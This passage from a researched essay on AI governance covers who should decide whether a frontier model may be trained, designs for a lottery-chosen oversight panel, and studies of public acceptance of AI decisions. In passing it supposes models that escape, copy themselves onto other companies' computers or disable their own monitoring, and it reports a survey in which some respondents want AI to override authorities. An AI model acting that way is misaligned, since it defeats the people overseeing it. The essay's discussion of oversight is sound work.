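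The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. The three also feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders would need to see the messages and the policy to judge between these accounts. Both could be partly right, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needs to know. A law could prevent that conflict by giving staff an explicit right to answer licensed evaluators' questions and requiring the evaluators to keep real secrets. A regulator, instead of the employer, could then investigate alleged leaks to evaluators.

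### Who counts as the public?

The attorneys general who negotiated with OpenAI answer to the voters of two American states, who make up about 0.5% of the world's population. An escaped model could also harm the other 99.5%, so if the public should ultimately choose the choosers, someone has to define which people that public includes.

In *After the Revolution?* (1970), the political scientist Robert Dahl complained that the great democratic philosophers had almost entirely neglected the question of who makes up "the people". Theorists now call this the boundary problem. A group can't settle it democratically, because it would first have to know who could vote on it. If Americans vote on whether foreigners should have a say in AI training, they have already excluded foreigners from that vote.

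A natural solution is to give everyone affected by a decision a say in it. Dahl took this principle seriously, but it is hard to apply. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin pointed out that who is affected depends on what the group decides, which may depend on who takes part. If a panel refuses permission for a model, the model endangers nobody abroad, but a panel without foreigners might be less likely to refuse. Goodin concluded that the principle should cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which in practice means nearly everyone in the world on nearly every question.

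Some theorists think this goes too far and would give a say only to the people a law binds. That fits ordinary taxes, but it would let a country pollute its neighbors without consulting them. Similarly, permission to train formally binds only the company and the country that grants it, yet people abroad can't opt out of the risk. Goodin also considered second-best arrangements, such as making a country compensate the outsiders it harms. That might work for a cyberattack, but no country could pay for a global catastrophe.

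It is also unclear whether everyone affected should have an equal say. People who live near a new data centre may have more to gain or lose from it than anyone else. For the worst risks the stakes are closer to equal, because a disaster that threatened everyone would harm a Kenyan about as much as an American. The argument for a global panel is therefore strongest for the risks where a mistake would do the most harm.

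A panel of 101 people drawn in proportion to the world's population would have about four Americans and about 35 members from China and India combined. The United States would probably not let such a panel decide what American companies may build. No worldwide register exists to draw names from, and some members' governments might punish them for their votes. A country with one per cent of the world's people, such as Germany, would have nobody on the panel in about 36% of purely random draws (0.99¹⁰¹).

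The Global Assembly of 2021 brought together 100 people from around the world, chosen partly by lottery, to discuss climate change online, but it could only make recommendations. A national panel can stop the company but has no mandate from most of the people at risk. Until a treaty creates something better, a national government could give people abroad the power to delay a permission and demand reasons for it. That would fall well short of an equal say, but the government could do it without anyone else's agreement.

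### Dividing the tasks

Much of the disagreement about who should sit on an oversight body comes from giving one body several different tasks. A citizens' assembly is well suited to questions of values, such as how much risk people should accept in exchange for faster medical research. This task doesn't require members to diagnose a fault in a model, and they can take months over it. The organisers can also choose them to resemble the public, which gives their answer some authority on a question that experts can't settle.

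Diagnosing an incident calls for specialists. If a model copies itself onto another company's computers, someone has to find out within hours how it did so and what else it can reach, and sharing the details with an assembly of a hundred people could help an attacker. Officials also have to decide on the emergency response before an assembly could meet, but the assembly can set limits in advance. For instance, it could allow officials to shut down a data centre for two weeks and forbid them to read its customers' private messages.

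Afterwards, an assembly could review whether the officials kept to those limits and whether the limits were sensible. Its members should be different from the people who set the limits, since people tend to defend their own rules.

The tasks can't be separated completely. Specialists who diagnose an incident decide whether it is serious enough to trigger emergency powers, and that partly depends on how bad they think a false alarm would be. An assembly could reduce this discretion by defining the trigger beforehand, for example as any unauthorised copy of a model outside the developer's computers. But it would probably fail to foresee some kinds of incident, and the specialists would have to use their judgement in those cases.

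### A scheme for the training decision

The nine-member panel could then do a narrower job than deciding what risk is worth taking. One possible scheme for choosing it, and the people around it, has these rules:

1. An assembly of 101 people, drawn by lot, proposes the highest acceptable risk and the limits on emergency powers. Voters accept or reject the proposal, and a new assembly revisits it every four years.
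2. The nine members apply that limit to each application. To qualify, candidates must find most of the flaws planted in old applications. They can't have worked for or invested in an AI developer in the past three years, or do so for five years after they leave.
3. Parliament, by a two-thirds vote, the national academy of sciences, and a jury of citizens drawn by lot each fill three seats from the list of qualified candidates.
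4. Members serve a single nine-year term. One seat falls vacant each year, and the three selectors take turns to fill it.
5. Permission takes six votes. The panel can use AI to analyse the evidence, but the model can't come from a company with an interest in the outcome.
6. A public agency licenses evaluators, assigns them at random and pays them from a levy on all developers. They report directly to the panel.
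7. In an emergency, officials can stop a training run for 14 days, but they can never permit one.
8. A global assembly can make the panel wait 90 days before a permission takes effect, and answer its objections in writing.
9. Each year a new jury reviews the panel's and officials' conduct. Parliament can remove members for a conflict of interest or for repeatedly missing planted flaws, but not for an unpopular verdict.

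Requiring six votes prevents any one selector from controlling the result. Its three appointees couldn't grant permission on their own, or block it, which takes four votes. A company that captured two selectors would still need at least eight years to fill all six of their seats. It would probably do better to influence the assembly's witnesses or pay for research that made the risk look smaller. Even if critics chose some of the witnesses, the company could outspend them on research.

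The panel is most vulnerable to capture at the beginning, because the selectors have to fill all nine seats at once. The first members could draw lots for terms of one, two, and so on up to nine years. The effect of a bad initial selection would then start to fade after a year, but the last original member would stay for nine years.

To test the scheme for incompetence, suppose each of the nine members notices a fatal flaw 60% of the time and wrongly objects to a sound application 10% of the time, like the first overseer in the earlier veto calculation. If their errors are independent, the six-vote rule would approve about 10% of flawed applications and about 99% of sound ones. A simple majority of five votes would approve about 27% of flawed applications.

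Those figures are optimistic, because nine people who read the same report would often miss the same flaw. The entry test might also favor people good at finding old kinds of mistake, so each year the agency would have to write new test cases with outside specialists, many of whom would have worked for AI companies. The ban on recent employees would make the panel more independent but probably less well informed, especially if AI methods changed a lot in three years. The panel could question current employees as witnesses without giving them a vote.

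The scheme does worst at including everyone its decisions affect. Citizens who can't spare the time will rarely serve on an assembly or jury, even if organisers pay them. Children and people not yet born get no vote, though they might live with the result longest. The global assembly can delay a permission for 90 days but can't refuse it, so people abroad would still depend on the panel's willingness to listen. A company could also move to a country with no panel.

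Parliament would have to pass the law that sets up the scheme, and a country's voters could approve it in a referendum and amend it later. For them, the chain of choosers would end with the voters themselves. Foreigners at risk would have no such vote, and a treaty giving them one would need the agreement of governments that many of them did not choose.

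## When do people accept the decision?

People could reject a well-chosen panel's decision or accept a badly chosen panel's. Researchers study this acceptance, or perceived legitimacy, mainly by asking people to rate decisions and the bodies that make them.

### How researchers measure acceptance

In a typical experiment, participants read a vignette, which is a short description of a decision. The researchers randomly choose whether it names a human, an AI or a mixture of the two as the decision-maker. Participants then rate how fair the process was, how much they trust it or how willing they would be to comply, usually on a five- or seven-point scale.

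These ratings can differ from one another, since someone may think a tax unfair and still pay it. Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*. An AI can deserve trust that people don't give it. Questionnaires mostly measure what people say, and people can say they trust an AI without acting on its advice.

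An average rating can also hide how dissatisfied the losers are. Suppose 60% of the public wanted the training to go ahead and the panel permits it. If the winners rate the process 6 out of 7 and the losers rate it 2, the average is 4.4. A process that gets 5 from the winners and 3 from the losers averages only 4.2, but its losers are less aggrieved. A government worried about resistance might prefer the second process, but it would have to ask the losers separately to learn that they were less aggrieved.

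### Human, AI and mixed deciders

People usually rate an AI that decides alone below a human, but often rate a human who uses an AI about as highly as one who doesn't. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes an early German study that Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich published in 2020. Their 572 participants read that the EU's annual budget was decided by politicians, by an AI, or by politicians choosing among an AI's suggestions. On a five-point scale of how much say citizens had, the politicians scored only 1.9. The AI scored about half a point below the politicians, and the mixed version about a quarter of a point below them. On the fairness of the process, the mixed version scored as well as the politicians.

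In a later experiment, *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) asked 1,205 German citizens about choosing sites for wind turbines, a decision with obvious local losers. The choice was made either by officials alone or by officials with AI support. Participants thought the officials alone were slightly better at taking account of citizens, but their ratings of the process and its results showed no detectable difference. Describing the energy supply as a security threat made no clear difference either. The study therefore offers no evidence that a government could make people readier to accept AI's help with the training decision by talking about a dangerous foreign rival.

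*Trust in artificial intelligence* (Orbán and Stefkovics, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,100 people in Hungary on decisions about medical diagnosis, hiring, transport and financial investment. Participants trusted decisions with human involvement more than automated ones in every area except investment. The difference was smaller or absent among people who understood AI well, worried little about privacy or had an open personality. But someone who dislikes an automated investment service can usually take their money elsewhere, so these results are weaker evidence about decisions that bind a whole country.

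Court decisions bind people who object to them. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 264 participants rated the same legal decision as less fair when they thought it came from an AI judge. They rated a decision made jointly by a human and an AI about as fair as a human's. Reason's *Kenya Survey* describes a nationally representative experiment in Kenya in which people considered an AI law clerk's influence on a case no less legitimate than a human clerk's.

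In the largest and most troubling of these studies, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), 7,651 people evaluated decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Some decisions came from a human, some from an algorithm, and some from a human who saw an algorithm's recommendation before making the final decision. According to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, the researchers also varied whether the human judge reviewed the case thoroughly or briefly. Participants rated the algorithm as less fair than the human, but adding a human reviewer removed the gap, even when the review was minimal. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

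Token oversight could make a flawed algorithm look legitimate, a danger Chen and his co-authors call "human-washing". The public may give human reviewers credit even though they often accept an AI's mistakes. If nine panel members signed an AI's report on the training after ten minutes, many people might consider the process as fair as if the panel had spent a month on the evidence.

### What closes the gap

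Giving reasons also helps people accept a decision. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested this on 4,250 people in Germany with three routine decisions: an asylum seeker's request to move, an application for a daycare place and an application to a master's programme. A human or an automated system made the decision and gave one of five kinds of explanation. These ranged from no explanation, to a statement only that the decision followed the applicable regulations, to the fullest explanations, which showed how the rules applied to that applicant or what would have had to be different for the answer to change.

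Participants again rated automated decisions as less fair overall. Individual explanations improved the ratings of both kinds of decision, but they improved the automated ones more and in some cases effectively closed the gap. In the training decision, "we would have granted permission if the model had not disabled its own monitoring" might therefore satisfy people better than a reference to the safety law. However, Henning and Langenbach wrote the explanations themselves instead of taking them from a working AI. Their result shows that people like specific reasons, but people might have responded just as well to specific reasons that were false.

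*Having Your Day in Robot Court*, an earlier study by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, found that giving people a hearing before an AI judge and making its decisions easier to interpret also narrowed the gap. Human judges' advantage seemed to come more from a belief that they were accurate and thorough than from doubts that people could have their say before a machine. If so, the gap may shrink in individual cases as AI's record improves, but surveys about political decisions suggest that believing AI is accurate often isn't enough for people to accept its decisions.

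### Surveys that favour AI

Some people already prefer decisions made by machines. Henning and Langenbach cite studies in which participants favoured automated decisions in traffic control, university admissions and law enforcement. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reported on a survey of 2,500 adults in seven European countries, a quarter of whom preferred the idea of AI making policy decisions instead of politicians.

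More recent figures come from Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys. *How the World Lives with AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's report on 2025, found that 58% of participants trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than those representatives. (The same organization's *Democracy and AI* gives 58% for the question about decisions, apparently a mix-up with the question about trust.) Also in 2025, 28% thought an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome.

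A later round surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries about what they wanted as well as what they believed. Again, about 37% thought AI could decide better than their representatives. But the Collective Intelligence Project reports that only 3.7% wanted an AI to make community decisions on their behalf. Even if all of them were among the 37%, about nine in ten of those who thought AI could decide better wanted something else. They seem to share the philosopher David Estlund's view that knowing best doesn't give someone the right to decide for others.

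This gives little support to a human panel, because only 8.4% wanted another person to decide for them. The most popular choice, at 49.7%, was an AI that helped people understand the issues while they made the decision themselves. Even when asked to assume that AI decided more accurately than humans, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence.

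The participants were not representative of the world's population. All had reliable internet access, and two-thirds were under 35. They may be friendlier to AI than the general public, which would make the 3.7% more striking and the 37% less so.

### An experiment in which everyone lost

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) studied losers' consent directly by having every participant lose. The researchers recruited 181 people in the United States, aiming for a political balance, and asked them to vote on three proposals: raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring to reduce inequality, and having companies strongly prioritise domestic applicants. Each participant then saw a staged result. Supporters of the higher wage were told it had failed, and opponents were told it had passed.

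The experiment varied what participants did before they saw the result. About half had earlier spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw a chart that arranged other participants by how strongly an AI predicted they would support the proposal. They opened three profiles, one each for low, medium and high predicted support, and could listen to those people describe their experiences in their own voices. They heard about six minutes of audio on average. Everyone else who voted went straight to the result.

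The table shows how much seeing the chart and profiles changed the answers of people who had not done the interview, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). An effect of 0.71 would move someone from the middle of the group to above about 76% of it.

| Measure | Effect | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Learned about the topics | 0.93 | 0.63 to 1.23 |
| Understood the decision | 0.77 | 0.47 to 1.07 |
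| Trusted the outcome | 0.71 | 0.41 to 1.01 |
| Would abide by the decision | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Felt that their input mattered | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.54 |
| Changed their support for the policies | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.28 |

People who saw the profiles also considered their opponents more rational and more worthy of respect, though they were no more eager to meet them. They trusted the outcome more without coming to agree with it, which is what losers' consent requires. Willingness to abide by the decision matters most for a government, but the effect on it was only about half as large as the effect on trust and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

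The interview made people feel more heard, by about half a standard deviation, but it reduced the trust gained from seeing the profiles by 0.53, from about 0.71 to 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewed participants had put more into the process and so took losing harder. If so, when a government interviews a million people about AI risk and then decides against many of them, those people might be less willing to accept the result than people it never interviewed.

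This experiment tested a tool for explaining decisions, so it can't show whether people would accept an AI's verdict. The results page told participants that a majority had decided, although they knew an AI had generated the proposals. In follow-up interviews, participants were happy for AI to collect and summarise opinions but did not want it to have the final say, especially when the stakes were high. The experiment also can't show which part of the tool worked, because participants received the chart, the life stories and the voices together.

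### Do outsiders accept a lottery panel?

None of these experiments included a panel drawn by lot, so they can't show whether people would accept one more readily than an AI. Other research suggests that a lottery wouldn't by itself persuade people to accept a decision they dislike. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues (2023), in *Public support for deliberative citizens' assemblies selected through sortition*, surveyed people in 15 Western European countries. Support for these assemblies was strongest among people who had less education, felt less politically competent or distrusted elites. But it depended partly on whether people expected an assembly to recommend policies they liked.

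The most pessimistic evidence on how people react to decisions comes from *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), in which Peter Esaiasson and colleagues argued that democratic governments can achieve little by improving their procedures. Across many experiments, the strongest influence by far on whether people accepted a decision was whether they got the outcome they wanted.

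Fulay and colleagues start from the opposite view, that acceptance depends more on whether the process seems fair. Their experiment can't settle the question, because it had no winners to compare with the losers. Both views could be partly right, since an explanation might make losers noticeably less resentful but still leave them much less content than the winners. One of Fulay's participants acknowledged the influence of the outcome: "When it went my way... they must have listened."

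Ireland's abortion referendum doesn't show whether a citizens' assembly helps people accept a decision they oppose either, because the two-thirds of voters who backed the assembly's proposal may simply have agreed with it. To find out, researchers would need to ask the other third whether the assembly made the result easier to accept, and separate the assembly's effect from the referendum's.

Researchers could test acceptance of the training decision directly. They could ask people whether they wanted the training to go ahead, then randomly assign them to one of eight groups, each told that permission had been either granted or refused by an AI, an AI with a human reviewer, nine experts or 101 citizens drawn by lot. The important comparison would be among people who didn't get the decision they wanted. For example, someone who feared the new model might accept permission more readily from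 101 fellow citizens than from an AI.

### What a rating can't establish

The staged results in Fulay's experiment show why acceptance doesn't make a decision legitimate. The researchers chose which profiles to display so that the average predicted support matched the result they had already picked. One participant suspected the percentages were not real, but hearing their own recording among the profiles reassured them. The recordings were genuine, but the overall result was still misleading. The researchers had good reasons for staging the results, but a company that wanted the public to accept its new model could use the same method.

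We also can't use a survey to apply Estlund's test of what every reasonable person could accept, because surveys count uninformed approval and unreasonable objections too.

Vignettes are also a poor guide to how people react when they have something to lose. Someone reading about an AI judge does not face a prison sentence. Lünich and colleagues cite German research in which 50% of people accepted wind farms in general, but only 35% accepted one within 500 metres of their home. Parties who opt in to AI arbitration do have something at stake, but they chose the process, so their satisfaction would be weak evidence of how people react when they have no choice.

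Opinions also change over time. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compares answers to the same questions from representative samples of about 1,500 Swiss people before and after the launch of ChatGPT, in early 2022 and summer 2023. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" across the decisions in the survey rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving decisions to humans alone rose from 18% to 26%. The surveys can't prove that ChatGPT caused this. But if opinion moved that far in about 18 months, a study from 2020, or even 2023, may be a bad guide to what people would accept from today's much more capable systems.

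### Why distrust still matters

A government can't ignore these ratings just because they are imperfect. Henning and Langenbach point to research showing that people are more likely to obey the law and cooperate with officials when they think procedures are fair. They also warn that officials who expect distrust may never adopt a tool that works better. In Flint, public pressure made the city drop a more effective tool it already had.

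The verdict determines whose distrust matters. If the panel permits the training, it can go ahead without help from the people who opposed it, but they can still protest, sue, block new data centres or vote out the government that set up the panel. If the panel refuses, the main loser is the company, which could train the model in secret or move abroad. A survey in which 80% of the public considered the refusal fair would not show that the company would obey it, so the government would still need inspectors.
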